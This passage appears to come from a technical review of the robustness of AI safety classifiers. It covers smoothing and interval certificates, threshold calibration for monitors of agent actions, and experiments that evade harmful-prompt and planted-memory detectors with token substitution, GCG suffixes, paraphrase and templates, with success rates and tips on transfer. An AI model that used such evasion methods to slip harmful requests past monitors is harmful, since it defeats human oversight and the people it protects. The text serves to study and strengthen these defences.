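Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, get an upper bound without looking inside the network. Their system makes many random copies of a text, swapping each word for one drawn from a set of up to 100 similar words, then runs the original classifier on every copy and takes a vote. For a safety detector, the smoothed score g would be the share of copies that the classifier flags, and the system would flag the text if g is at least 0.5.

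The bound comes from the overlap between these sets. Suppose the attacker replaces a word with a synonym, and 90 of the 100 random substitutes are the same for both words. Then at that position the attack makes no difference 90% of the time. For several replacements the overlaps multiply, so the score g can change by at most

q = 1 − (overlap₁ × overlap₂ × … × overlapₘ),

where the product runs over the m words with the smallest overlaps. With two possible labels, the certificate holds when g − 0.5 is greater than q. This is the crossing condition again, with q as the upper bound on R.

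If every overlap is 0.9, three replacements give q = 0.271, and the system can certify any text for which at least 78% of the copies are flagged. Seven replacements give q = 0.522, and even a unanimous vote isn't enough. Ye and colleagues still certify long reviews in which the attacker may replace every word, because many overlaps are exactly 1. The attacker can't replace a word that has no synonyms, and the words in a small group of synonyms all share the same set of substitutes.

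On film reviews, TextFooler, the attack that ranks words by deletion, reduced the accuracy of undefended BERT from 91% to 20.1%. Smoothed BERT was provably correct on 87.35% of reviews under every substitution in the synonym table. On Amazon product reviews, the smoothed convolutional classifier was provably correct on only 24.92%, compared with at most 14% for interval methods.

More randomness makes the bound tighter but the classifier worse. With 20 substitutes per word, a smoothed convolutional classifier was right on 88.5% of unaltered film reviews and provably right on 65.6%. With 100 substitutes, the figures were 88.1% and 81.2%. With 1,000, they were 67.5% and 65.1%, which left a gap of only 2.4 percentage points for an attacker to exploit, but the classifier was wrong on about a third of reviews without any attack.

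The system estimates g from a finite number of copies, so a certificate can be wrong with some small probability that the operator chooses, such as 1%. Each text also requires one classifier run per copy. The proof applies only to the vote, so an operator who certifies the smoothed detector but deploys the original one has no guarantee. Ye and colleagues also prove that a tighter bound would require more information about the classifier than the vote shares, because for any given shares there is some classifier on which an attack achieves the full change q.

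Later work extends smoothing to larger language models. *CluCERT* (2025) draws synonyms from WordNet and embedding similarity, and filters the text before computing the guarantee. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to harmful prompts. It classifies many random subsets of a prompt's tokens and certifies how many tokens can be edited without changing the majority classification.

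Suppose a detector votes on random subsets of 5 tokens from a 20-token prompt. If the attacker has edited two tokens, 55% of the subsets contain neither of them, so the vote can shift by at most 45 percentage points, and a certificate needs about 95% of the subsets to look harmful. With three edits, only 40% of the subsets contain no edited tokens, and no certificate is possible. Keeping fewer tokens would make certification easier because fewer subsets would contain edits, but a detector will often fail to recognise a harmful request from three or four random words.

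### A certificate for a recurrent safety classifier

Thapliyal applies interval bounds to a small classifier that reads a text one token at a time. The classifier keeps a list of numbers, its state, and updates it at each token:

xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + B uₜ,

where uₜ is the embedding of the token and A and B are matrices of learned weights. A final weighted sum turns the state into a logit. The attacker may move every coordinate of every embedding by up to δ.

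Uncertainty about the state carries over from one token to the next. Write ‖A‖ for the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A. At each token, the half-width r of the interval around the state is at most ‖A‖ times the previous half-width, plus a new contribution of δ‖B‖. If ‖A‖ < 1, which Thapliyal calls the contraction condition, old uncertainty shrinks before new uncertainty arrives, and the half-width never exceeds

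r = δ‖B‖ / (1 − ‖A‖).

If ‖A‖ = 0.9 and each token contributes 0.01, the half-width is at most 0.1 however long the text is. Thapliyal's classifier reached ‖A‖ = 1.091 when trained without a constraint, and at that value the same contribution per token would allow a half-width of almost 29 after 64 tokens.

The condition is sufficient but not in general necessary, although Thapliyal describes it as the exact dividing line between classifiers that can and cannot be certified. For example, if A's only non-zero entry is a 2 that feeds the second number of the state into the first, then ‖A‖ = 2, but any uncertainty disappears after two steps and the interval stays bounded. The interval can also be wider than the true range of scores, although the paper claims it is exact. If two numbers in the state always rise and fall together and the output subtracts one from the other, the true output doesn't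 change, but the interval widens because it is calculated as if they were independent.

To test the condition, Thapliyal trained one classifier with a penalty that pushed ‖A‖ just below 1 and another without it. The table gives the share of correctly classified comments that each classifier could certify.

| δ | Toxic: with penalty | Toxic: without | All comments: with penalty | All comments: without |
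|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 58.8% | 24.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.0005 | 23.5% | 6.1% | 36.9% | 9.7% |
| 0.001 | 11.8% | 0% | 25.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.002 | 5.9% | 0% | 12.7% | 0% |

The main comparison is 59% against 41% at a radius of 0.0001, though one passage of the paper gives 68% instead of 59%. The toxic columns matter more for an attacker who wants harmful text to pass, and the penalty makes a bigger difference there, but the counts are small. The smallest samples that fit the percentages are 34 toxic comments for one classifier and 33 for the other, so 58.8% and 24.2% probably represent about 20 and 8 comments.

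The radius of 0.0001 is also tiny. Thapliyal found that it is well below the average distance between the embeddings of a word and the same word with a letter missing. A radius of 0.001 reaches only the closest synonyms, and at that radius the better classifier certified about one toxic comment in nine. These comparisons are rough because the radius covers small shifts to every token, whereas a substitution moves one token a long way.

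Small margins were the main limit on certification. Correctly classified toxic comments had an average logit of 0.14, while at a radius of 0.001 the half-width of the output interval was between 0.11 and 0.18 for most comments. The upper bound on R was therefore about as large as the margin. A classifier that separated toxic from harmless comments more widely could have certified more comments with the same bound.

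None of this carries over to the detector on Mamba-130M that Thapliyal attacked by token substitution, because that detector has nonlinear parts and the proof covers a smaller, linear toy model with a state of eight numbers and a vocabulary of 3,000 words.

It is hard to accept Thapliyal's further claim that the recurrent detector can be certified but logistic regression on the average embedding, which detected harmful prompts at least as well, cannot be certified at any radius. Jia and colleagues certified 68.9% of film reviews for a classifier that averages word vectors and passes the result through a small network. Plain logistic regression is even easier to certify because its logit is additive, so an operator can compute R exactly for real tokens, not just for small movements in embedding space.

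### Setting the threshold with an attacker in mind

The certificates so far each concern a single text. An operator may care more about the share of harmful texts that get through, and may be willing to move the threshold to control it. Ray (2026) works out how far the threshold would have to move in *What Can Be Enforced?*, which studies detectors that screen the actions of AI agents, such as sending an email or making a payment, and block any action that scores at or above the threshold.

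To keep the chance of missing a violation at or below a target t when there is no attacker, the operator scores n known violations and sets the threshold at the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)t rounded down. If an agent takes H actions in an episode, a target of t = δ/H for each action is enough to keep the chance of any miss below δ.

Ray then adds an attacker who knows the scoring function and the threshold and can alter the text that the detector sees, up to a budget ρ. The action itself stays the same and remains a violation. Let η be the largest increase in the miss rate that such an attacker can cause at a given threshold. In the terms used above, η is the share of violations that the detector would normally catch but whose margin is smaller than R. Let η̄ be the largest value of η over all thresholds. Ray proves that the chance of an unsafe episode is at most δ + Hη̄, and that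 the operator can restore the original guarantee by calibrating to the tighter target

t = δ/H − η̄.

Suppose an agent takes five actions and the operator accepts a 10% chance of an unsafe episode. The ordinary target is a miss rate of 0.10/5 = 2% per action. If the attacker can raise the miss rate by at most half a percentage point, the risk under that target could be as high as 5 × 2.5% = 12.5%. The tighter target subtracts the half point in advance, giving 1.5% per action, which brings the total back to 10%. It also raises the smallest usable sample from 49 known violations to 66, because with fewer the formula gives k = 0 and the rule blocks everything. If the attacker can raise the miss rate by 2 points or more, the target is zero or negative, and the operator has to block everything regardless of the sample size.

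The result requires that future violations, apart from the attack, be statistically interchangeable with those in the calibration set. It also requires a proven upper limit on η̄. Searching for attacks can't prove one, because a failed search only shows that one attacker did not succeed. Ray's own test, which inserted one fixed sentence instead of substituting tokens, raised the miss rate of 8 of 11 language-model judges by 20 to 60 percentage points at a threshold of 0.5. If those figures are accurate, they rule out the tighter calibration for those 8 judges at any per-action target of 20% or below, at least against an attacker who may insert that much text.

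Even without an attack, a calibrated detector can block many harmless requests. With Gemma-2-9B as the judge and a target of 10%, the detector missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests. At a target of 5%, all 23 judges that Ray tested had too few calibration examples and blocked everything.

Catching every attacked violation means blocking even more harmless actions when the two receive the same scores. Suppose an attacker can bring violations down to any score from 0.1 upwards, and 70% of harmless actions also score 0.1 or more. To catch every attacked violation, the threshold must be 0.1 or lower, so it also blocks those 70%. Ray proves more generally that if attacked violations can receive any score that harmless actions do, a rule based on the score alone can catch them all only by blocking every action.

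## Experiments on trained safety classifiers

Thapliyal reports that token substitution guided only by the classifier's score brought 28 of 30 harmful prompts below the threshold, with at most ten replacements each. But the classifier was very small, and the larger ones discussed below were tested against different attacks, which used gradients or rewrote the whole prompt.

### A small recurrent classifier

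The classifier that Thapliyal attacked has 54,049 parameters. It takes token embeddings from Mamba-130M's lookup table but doesn't run the language model, so any sensitivity to context must come from its own two recurrent layers. Without an attack, it flagged all 100 harmful requests in the JailbreakBench benchmark, whether plain or wrapped in one of five templates. It also flagged 517 of 520 harmful prompts in a second benchmark, AdvBench.

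The attack used 30 plain requests, ten steps, the 15 most similar tokens at the chosen position and a threshold of 0 on the logit. With black-box access, 28 prompts (93.3%) crossed the threshold. With white-box access, which used gradients to pick up to five promising positions at each step, all 30 crossed. The 95% confidence intervals are 78% to 99% for the black-box attack and 88% to 100% for the white-box attack, so the experiment doesn't show that gradients improve the success rate. Gradients do reduce the number of queries. The black-box search needs about 350 queries for a 20-token prompt, while the white-box search needs ten gradient calculations and a few trial replacements after each.

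Thapliyal plots the scores before and after the attack but doesn't state the average reduction. To cross 0, a prompt's score must fall by at least its starting value, and plain requests scored 3.68 on average in a sample of 20. The successful attacks therefore probably lowered the logit by at least 3.7 on average, or 0.37 per replacement. A logit of 3.68 corresponds to a probability of about 0.975, so these prompts did not start close to the threshold.

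The attacked prompts were almost certainly in the training data, because JailbreakBench has only 100 harmful requests, and Thapliyal used 100 of its requests for training and 100 for evaluation. This overlap would normally raise the starting scores and make the attack harder. It could also make the attack easier if the classifier had partly memorised the exact wording, since its score might then drop quickly when the wording changed. The result on AdvBench suggests that the classifier doesn't rely only on memorised wording, but nobody has tested the attack on AdvBench prompts.

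Another attack on the same classifier failed. It shifted the embeddings of 20 plain requests over 100 gradient steps instead of replacing tokens, with a total shift of at most 0.5 per prompt. The mean score fell from 3.681 to 3.675, and no prompt crossed the decision threshold. Thapliyal attributes this to the margin of about 3.7 far exceeding the budget of 0.5, but the margin is a difference in logits and the budget is a distance between embeddings, so the two can't be compared. A likelier reason is that replacing a token moves its embedding much further than this budget allowed. A detector that resists small embedding shifts can therefore still fail when whole tokens are replaced, which is also why the contraction certificate gives so little assurance here.

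### Whether the request survived

Thapliyal did not test whether the altered prompts still made the same harmful request, and the design of the attack gives reason to doubt that they did. The black-box search took the 15 nearest tokens at each position without requiring a minimum similarity, so a token with no close neighbours still got 15 candidates. The white-box search ranked the entire vocabulary at every position, with no similarity requirement.

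The search also starts with the words that most affect the score. In Thapliyal's map of token contributions, words such as "malware" and "weapon" raise the score most. Replacing such a noun can make the request harmless.

The only evidence on this point is a plot for the white-box attack, which shows the similarity between the original and altered texts against the share of tokens changed. Thapliyal takes it to show that evasion doesn't need large surface changes. But a small surface change, such as replacing one key noun, can still change what a text asks for, and the paper has no such plot for the black-box attack. The 93.3% is therefore the rate of threshold crossings, and the rate at which harmful requests got through could be much lower.

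### Why the attack failed on templates

Both attacks had a 0% success rate on prompts wrapped in templates. A template surrounds the request with fixed text, such as an instruction to play a character without rules. Thapliyal does not say how many wrapped prompts the attacks tried. The paper attributes the failures to the template spreading the harmful signal over many positions, so that a few replacements can't remove it.

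A simpler explanation is that wrapped prompts are longer. The classifier averages its output over all tokens, so ten replacements affect a larger share of a short prompt's average. Suppose that each token contributes independently. To lower the score by 3.7, each of ten replacements must lower its own token's contribution by 7.4 in a 20-token prompt, but by 37 in a 100-token prompt. The classifier also normalises each token's output before averaging, which limits how large a contribution can get, so above some length ten replacements might not be enough even if every one were ideal. (The recurrent layers complicate this, because replacing a token also changes the outputs at later positions.)

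Thapliyal's other measurements only partly support the idea that the signal is spread out. As the classifier reads a wrapped prompt, the score stays low through the template and rises at the request. The template's tokens contribute little, and some lower the score. That suggests the signal is concentrated in the request. But wrapped and plain prompts had nearly the same average scores, and averaging over a template that contributes so little should have made the wrapped prompts' scores lower.

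The signal is spread across tokens in plain prompts too. Thapliyal trained logistic regressions on different parts of the prompt and measured how often each one ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one. The regression on the average of all tokens did so 99.8% of the time, compared with 72% for the last token and 52% for the first, which is close to chance. Yet ten replacements brought nearly all the plain prompts below the threshold, so a spread-out signal alone can't explain why the wrapped ones stayed above it.

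The length explanation has some indirect support. When Thapliyal varied prompt length from 5 to 120 tokens, scores were least stable between 5 and 15 tokens, as we would expect if each token has more weight in a shorter average. But Thapliyal did not repeat the attack at different lengths.

The classifier may also have learned that the template itself is a sign of harm. Its training data included 200 harmful requests in templates, and Thapliyal doesn't mention any harmless ones. The parts listed add up to 572 of the 770 training examples, so the rest may include some. If the classifier did learn this, the score would stay high whatever the attack did to the request, and the classifier would also flag harmless role play.

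Two simple experiments would help separate these explanations. One is to put harmless requests in the same templates and see whether the classifier still flags them. The other is to let the attack replace a fixed share of the tokens instead of a fixed number. I suspect length accounts for much of the difference, because its effect follows directly from the averaging, but the reported results aren't enough to confirm this.

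The operator can't rely on attackers to use templates. Attackers can send the plain request instead, unless they need the template to keep the model behind the detector from refusing.

### What a higher threshold does to the attack

Raising the threshold from 0 to 2.46 cut the false positive rate on hard harmless prompts from 55.7% to 1.0%, but shrank a typical margin from about 3.7 to about 1.2. An attack that gained 0.37 per replacement would need four replacements instead of ten, which for a 20-token prompt would reduce the black-box search from about 350 queries to 140. It could need even fewer, since early replacements in a greedy search often gain more than later ones.

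After the attack, 28 of the 30 plain prompts scored below 0, and therefore below the higher threshold of 2.46, so the classifier would have flagged at most two of them at that threshold.

The effect could be larger for wrapped prompts. Their 0% success rate applies to a threshold of 0, and they started with about the same scores as plain prompts, so their typical margin would also shrink to about 1.2. If ten replacements lowered a wrapped prompt's score from 3.7 to 2.2, the attack would fail at the old threshold but succeed at the new one. We can't tell how many wrapped prompts would cross the new threshold without knowing how much their scores fell.

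Lowering the threshold would bring back the false positives. Roughly half of the hard harmless prompts score between 0 and 2.46, so an attacked prompt in that range scores the same as many legitimate questions about security or chemistry. To catch the attacked prompts without flagging those questions, the operator needs a classifier that separates the two better.

### Attacks on DeBERTa

Leong's main target, DeBERTa, has about 1,600 times as many parameters as Thapliyal's classifier and processes each word in context. Attacks on DeBERTa varied widely in success, depending on the method.

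| Attack | What the attacker uses | What changes | Crossings at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | Gradients and scores | 20 tokens added after the request | 47 of 100 |
| Guided paraphrase | Scores | The whole wording, up to 20 times | 1 of 30 |
| Templates | Ready-made patterns | Text added around the request | 1% |

The suffix attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients at each step to propose replacements for tokens in the suffix, scores a sample of them and keeps the best. The original request stays in the text word for word, so the main doubt about Thapliyal's result doesn't apply. But this doesn't show that a model would carry out the request with 20 strange tokens attached.

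When the suffix attack worked, it usually pushed the score far below the threshold. Leong checked 22 successful texts by hand, and in 20 of them the score had fallen from at least 0.95 to at most 0.01. That is a drop of at least 7.5 in logits, whereas going from 0.95 to 0.5 takes only 2.9. Any threshold between 0.01 and 0.95 would have failed to stop these 20 attacks.

Longer suffixes may work better. In a small test on ten prompts, suffixes of 10, 20 and 40 tokens succeeded on 7, 8 and 9 prompts respectively, but this difference could easily be chance. The 8 out of 10 at 20 tokens is well above the 47 out of 100 in the main experiment, so the prompts or settings probably differed.

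The paraphrase attack used GPT-5.1 as the rewriting model. It succeeded once, with a score of 0.47, just below the threshold. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 0.1% to 17%. The test used 600 rewrites instead of the planned 10,000, and Leong didn't run the planned check that the paraphrases kept their meaning. However, gpt-4o-mini gave the successful paraphrase a risk score of 1.0, which suggests that it still contained the harmful request.

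The template attack had the least success. Leong suggests that DeBERTa had seen similar templates in WildGuardMix, the collection of labelled prompts used to fine-tune it. That would also explain why searching for strange new text worked much better than reusing known patterns.

The table does not isolate the benefit of using gradients, because the suffix attack also changed the text differently and had a far larger search. It ran for 250 steps, and in a related experiment Leong used a search width of 256 candidates per step. At that width, 250 steps would score 64,000 texts per prompt, while the paraphrase attack scored at most 20. Paraphrasing also tries to preserve meaning, which rules out most of the texts a token search could reach.

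These experiments don't include a token search on DeBERTa guided only by the score. On Thapliyal's classifier, such a search did nearly as well as one with gradients, so a patient black-box attacker might get closer to 47% than to 3% on DeBERTa. But DeBERTa is a different classifier, and the suffix search may need gradients to find useful tokens in a large vocabulary.

### Whether the suffixes carry over to Llama Guard

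An attacker who can't query the target might optimise a text against another classifier and hope it also works on the target. Leong tested this by taking 50 suffixes that had succeeded against DeBERTa and scoring the texts with Llama Guard 3. None crossed the threshold, which gives a 95% upper bound of 7.1% on the transfer rate.

Some suffixes did lower Llama Guard's score, for example from about 0.99 to about 0.81. In logits, the score fell from about 4.6 to 1.45, roughly two thirds of the way to the threshold. An attack that started with such a suffix and continued on Llama Guard itself would have a much shorter distance to cover, but no one has tried this.

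The figure of 0 in 50 also depends on how many of the original prompts Llama Guard flagged, which Leong doesn't state. A prompt that Llama Guard had already rated safe couldn't cross the threshold, and Llama Guard misses some harmful prompts even without an attack. Leong also optimised suffixes directly against Llama Guard, but the ten prompts in that test had an average starting score of 0.057 and none started above 0.5, so the test can't show how well Llama Guard withstands a direct attack.

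Optimising against two classifiers at once worked better than relying on transfer. Leong used gradients from two training checkpoints of a larger DeBERTa model and got both scores below 0.5 for 6 of the 13 prompts that both checkpoints had flagged. The checkpoints came from the same training run, so this result is weak evidence about pairs as different as DeBERTa and Llama Guard.

### Synonyms against a memory detector

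The attacks described so far had to lower the score by a large amount, but a small reduction can be enough if the score starts close to the threshold. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) gives an example from a detector for planted memories in AI agents.

Some agents store texts from earlier sessions and retrieve the ones most similar to a new query. An attacker who plants a false memory must therefore make it resemble the queries that should trigger it. To catch such entries, the MEMSAD detector scores each new entry by its similarity to recent queries and flags it if the score is more than two standard deviations above the average for harmless entries. MEMSAD is only loosely comparable to the safety classifiers above, because its score measures similarity instead of harmful content and it learns only an average and a standard deviation from harmless examples.

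Gowda assumes an attacker who knows the average, the spread and the threshold setting. The attacker replaces words with synonyms from a list of more than 60 pairs, choosing only replacements that lower the score. The altered entry must still rank among the five entries the agent would retrieve. The table shows the results for three ways of planting a memory.

| Planting method | Flagged before substitution | Passed after substitution | Average replacements | Change in similarity |
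|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 0% | 100% | 4.2 | −0.01 |
| MINJA | 40% | 80% | 3.8 | −0.02 |
| InjecMEM | 20% | 100% | 5.1 | −0.01 |

Substitution did not reduce how often the agent retrieved the planted entries. Measuring retrieval is a better check than Thapliyal's experiment had, because it tests whether the altered text still serves part of its purpose. It doesn't test whether the agent would then act on the false memory.

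The pass rates of 80% to 100% overstate the effect of substitution, because the detector already missed most of the entries before substitution. If the rates before and after substitution come from the same calibration, substitution removed half of the detections for MINJA and all of them for InjecMEM, and there were none to remove for AgentPoison. The detector caught every AgentPoison entry when Gowda calibrated it on queries containing the attack's trigger phrase, but Gowda doesn't say which calibration was used for the evasion results.

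Gowda also proves a limit on how far synonyms can move the score. If each replacement moves an entry's embedding by at most ε, then r replacements change the score by at most r × ε. This holds because the score is built from cosine similarities between unit vectors, and such a similarity can't change by more than the vector moves. With ε at about 0.004, five replacements lower the score by at most 0.02.

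The paper presents this as a loophole, because the attacker can change the words while the entry stays easy to retrieve. But a synonym that barely moves the embedding can't lower the score much either, so an entry that scores 0.05 above the threshold needs at least 13 replacements to cross it. The attack works on entries that were only just over the threshold. Gowda also says the condition for guaranteed detection still held for MINJA after substitution, which is hard to reconcile with 80% of MINJA's entries passing.

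One remedy is to add a signal that changes when a word is replaced with a synonym. Gowda added statistics on short sequences of characters. Detection of InjecMEM entries rose from 20% to 60% for the original entries and from 0% to 40% for those with substitutions.

### Possible reasons for the gap with prompted scorers

Leong also tried token substitution on gpt-4o-mini, a prompted scorer, but it lowered the score by at most 0.2, and the score stayed above the threshold. Thapliyal's much higher success rate could have several causes, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

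The most important difference may be that Leong's substitutions on prompted scorers were confined to text added after the request, while Thapliyal's search could replace words in the request itself. A scorer that responds to the meaning of a request is unlikely to lower its score while the full request remains. The score might fall much more if the attacker could replace the main verb or noun, though some of those reductions would be correct because the request's meaning would have changed.

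The precision of the score could matter just as much. Thapliyal's search can keep a replacement that lowers the logit by 0.01, but prompted scorers often answer in steps of 0.1. If Thapliyal's classifier reported its probability to one decimal place, a prompt with a logit of 3.68 would appear as 1.0, and the reported score would not change until the logit fell below 2.94. A single replacement would have to lower the logit by 0.74, about twice the estimated average gain, to change the reported score. Rounding the classifier's output and repeating the attack would be an easy way to test this.

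The scorers also differ in how they use context. Thapliyal's classifier works from fixed token embeddings, so substituting a neighbouring token can change its score even when the rest of the sentence makes the meaning obvious. A large language model can plausibly use the rest of the sentence to work out what an odd word stands for. But reading in context does not prevent attacks by itself, since DeBERTa also does this and the suffix attack still succeeded on 47 of 100 prompts.

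The small amount of training data may also contribute to the weakness. Thapliyal's classifier learned from 770 examples, which can't cover many of the strange texts a token search produces. Training it on attacked prompts, which Thapliyal lists as future work, would show how much of the weakness comes from this gap.

Starting scores are a less likely cause. Thapliyal's prompts began at the equivalent of 0.975, while gpt-4o-mini's score began at about 0.83 and fell by 0.2. A classifier's probabilities and the numbers a language model writes aren't on the same scale, but there is no sign that Thapliyal's prompts had an easier start.

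## Experiments on other text classifiers, and whether the meaning survives

Researchers tried word substitution on classifiers of film reviews and news long before anyone tried it on safety scores. The early success rates were nearly as high as Thapliyal's 28 out of 30. Later studies had people read the altered texts, which Thapliyal's study did not do, and found that many of the texts no longer meant the same as the originals.

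### TextFooler and BERT-Attack

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) tested TextFooler on 1,000 texts from each of several datasets. The attack takes up to 50 synonyms for a word, keeps those with the same part of speech, and rejects any replacement that moves the embedding of the whole text too far. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma et al., 2020) took its candidate replacements from BERT instead. Both attacks use the classifier's scores and stop as soon as the label changes.

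The table gives their results against BERT-based classifiers. The success rate is the share of correctly classified texts whose label the attack changed, calculated from the accuracy before and after it.

| Texts | Average words | TextFooler: success | Words changed | Queries | BERT-Attack: success | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 | 86.6% | 16.7% | 166 | – | – | – |
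| Long film reviews | 215 | 85.0% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 87.5% | 4.4% | 454 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 93.2% | 13.9% | 827 | 94.7% | 4.1% | 273 |
| News by topic | 43 | 86.7% | 22.0% | 357 | 88.7% | 15.4% | 213 |
| Real or fake news | 885 | 80.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 | 84.2% | 1.1% | 1,558 |

BERT-Attack succeeded slightly more often, changed fewer words and used between a third and three fifths of the queries.

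These rates combine attacks in both directions, such as positive to negative and negative to positive, and one direction can be much harder than the other. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a classifier label a real news article as fake, but much harder to make it label a fake article as real. An attacker may have the same difficulty lowering a harmful text's score, because one suspicious word can be enough to raise it and the attacker may have to replace every such word.

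Both teams asked people to label a sample of the altered texts. Jin and colleagues used two judges and 100 short film reviews, which the attack had altered to fool an older recurrent classifier rather than BERT. The judges' labels for the original and altered versions matched 92% of the time. Li and colleagues used three annotators, who correctly labelled 91% of the original long reviews and 85% of the altered ones. The annotators' accuracy fell from 90% to 70% on sentence pairs, where a single word can decide whether one sentence follows from the other. Li and colleagues acknowledge that BERT sometimes proposes antonyms or unrelated words as substitutes.

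### The objection from Morris and colleagues

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argued that earlier studies had often erred by asking people to rate how "similar" two texts were, since judges may give a high rating just because only a few words differ. They instead asked judges whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed that an attack should average at least 4. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and an older genetic attack's averaged 2.70.

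One example is a film review that praised a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler turned this into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which changed BERT's label from positive to negative. The attack counts as a success, but many readers would agree with the new label.

Morris and colleagues then reran TextFooler with stricter limits, which they set using human ratings. Each new word's embedding had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the old word's. (Jin and colleagues give the original attack's limit as 0.7, while Morris and colleagues give it as 0.5.) The altered text as a whole had to have a similarity of at least 0.98 to the original, and a grammar checker had to find no new errors.

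| Texts | Success before | Success with stricter limits | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating with stricter limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

On two datasets of sentence pairs, success fell from about 95% to 7.2% and 14.8%.

The limit on word similarity made the most difference. Without it, success rose again to 52.9% on short film reviews, 74.6% on Yelp and 87.1% on long film reviews. Removing only the grammar checker raised success by less than two percentage points on every dataset, so an attacker gains little by ignoring grammar.

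A more thorough search did not help much either. On short movie reviews with the strict limits, a genetic algorithm succeeded 12.0% of the time and greedy search 10.6%, although the genetic algorithm used about 4,430 queries per text and greedy search only 27. The strict limits had removed most of the replacements that could change the label, so a better search had few left to find.

The true rate of meaning-preserving attacks could be higher or lower than these figures, because a similarity limit of 0.9 rejects some good synonyms, and an average rating of 4 still allows for individual texts whose meaning changed. Some attacks still expose real failures of the classifier. In one case, changing "film" to "films" was enough to change BERT's label.

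Texts that have lost their meaning can also harm a common defence, which is to add attacked texts to the training data with their original labels. Jin and colleagues reported that this raised BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues found no significant gain in robustness. In their tests, training on TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while training on examples made with the stricter limits did not. An operator who labels attacked prompts "harmful" without reading them may similarly teach a safety detector to flag harmless text.

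### Later checks

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a much larger test with 378 people, nine attacks and three sets of reviews. Readers correctly labelled 88.8% of the original texts and 71.9% of the altered ones. The paper says that readers would put 28% of altered texts in a different class, but readers also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the attacks added about 17 percentage points to the error rate. Readers correctly labelled 85.9% of the texts altered by TextFooler, which was not significantly different from the originals. The figure was 71.1% for BERT-Attack and 55.4%, not far above chance, for two other attacks that take candidates from a language model.

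Preserving a text's label is easier than preserving its meaning. Readers labelled TextFooler's altered texts about as accurately as the originals, but when they saw both versions together, they rated how well the meaning was preserved at only 2.47 out of 4.

Results from other human checks of TextFooler also vary. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) rated it generally the best of the attacks it compared, including on how well the altered text paraphrased the original. In *AdvExpander* (2020), people judged whether two questions had the same meaning, and their accuracy fell to 71.5% on TextFooler's texts. One replacement had turned "mechanical engineer" into "mechanised engineer".

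*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports the most recent human evaluation and the worst result. Evaluators judged that only 7% of the attack's samples kept their original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. These figures probably overstate the problem for substitution in general, because the attack could also delete words and 96% of the samples targeted an adversarially trained classifier. The attack also scored lower than any other team's in that round. Even so, its automatic evaluation had looked much better than the human one, so the gap that Morris and colleagues found is not confined to older attacks.

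Two other recent studies found low success rates for word swaps, though neither result rests on human ratings. *destroR* (2025) found one word-swap method close to ineffective on Bangla text, because the language model proposing replacements rarely found one that kept the meaning and changed the label. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) attacked language models used as classifiers, guiding the swaps by the models' stated confidence and drawing on a list of vetted synonyms. In one test, the attack changed 8.2% of correct answers with one synonym per word and 20.7% with five. These percentages are consistent with 7 of 85 texts and 18 of 87, so the samples were small. This setup is closer to an attack on a prompted scorer than the tests on BERT are.

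### Why automatic similarity is a weak check

Many studies still rely on a computed similarity between the original and altered texts. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), for example, reports similarities above 0.98 for TextFooler and BERT-Attack on scientific papers and describes most of the changes as preserving the meaning. But a similarity score for a whole text can stay high when only one important word changes.

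Across Jin and colleagues' text classification experiments, the share of words changed explained 94% of the variation in similarity scores, which suggests that the scores mostly reflect how many words the attack changed. The analysis seems to use averages for each dataset and classifier, so the relation could be weaker for individual texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the number of changed words had no effect on whether readers still gave the correct label, although larger edits lowered their ratings for meaning. A small edit budget and a high similarity score are therefore poor evidence that a particular text kept its label.

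Judging from examples whether the meaning survives can also be misleading. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) calls the replacement of "Congress" with "Senate" subtle. This is reasonable for a classifier that sorts news by topic, since the article is still about politics, but the article is now wrong about which body voted.

### Why this matters more for safety scores

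Suppose a school's chatbot has a filter that flags requests to do a pupil's homework, and a pupil types "write my history essay". A token search could lower the filter's score in several ways:

| Altered request | Should the filter flag it? | Does the pupil get what they wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| compose my history essay | Yes | Yes |
| write my geography essay | Yes | No |
| review my history essay | No | No |

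If all three score below the threshold, they count equally toward an attack success rate. But passing the request for a review is correct, and only "compose my history essay" gets the pupil the essay they wanted. Nothing in the search favors "compose". The search may well end on "review", because if a filter's score depends on what the request means, it should fall most when the request becomes harmless.

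Attacks on a perfect safety scorer could therefore have a high measured success rate if nobody checks whether the altered texts keep their meaning. This is less likely with film reviews, where the sentiment usually depends on many words, but whether a request is harmful can depend on one verb or noun.

The detector's failure rate is the attack success rate multiplied by the share of crossings that preserve the request. If 90 out of 100 texts cross the threshold and 30 of those 90 preserve the request, the detector has failed on 30 texts. With a share of 7%, as in the BeamAttack evaluation, it would have failed on about six. Nobody has measured this share for token substitution on a safety score, and the figures from reviews and misinformation vary too widely to predict it.

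Human standards could also be too strict for this purpose. Someone who posts hate speech or sends a phishing email needs people to understand it, but the reader of a harmful prompt is a language model, which may work out what a clumsy sentence means. Dyrmishi and colleagues make an exception for attacks on systems that don't involve people. A better test is to give the altered prompt to the model behind the detector and have a judge check whether the reply answers the original request, and not a different harmful one.

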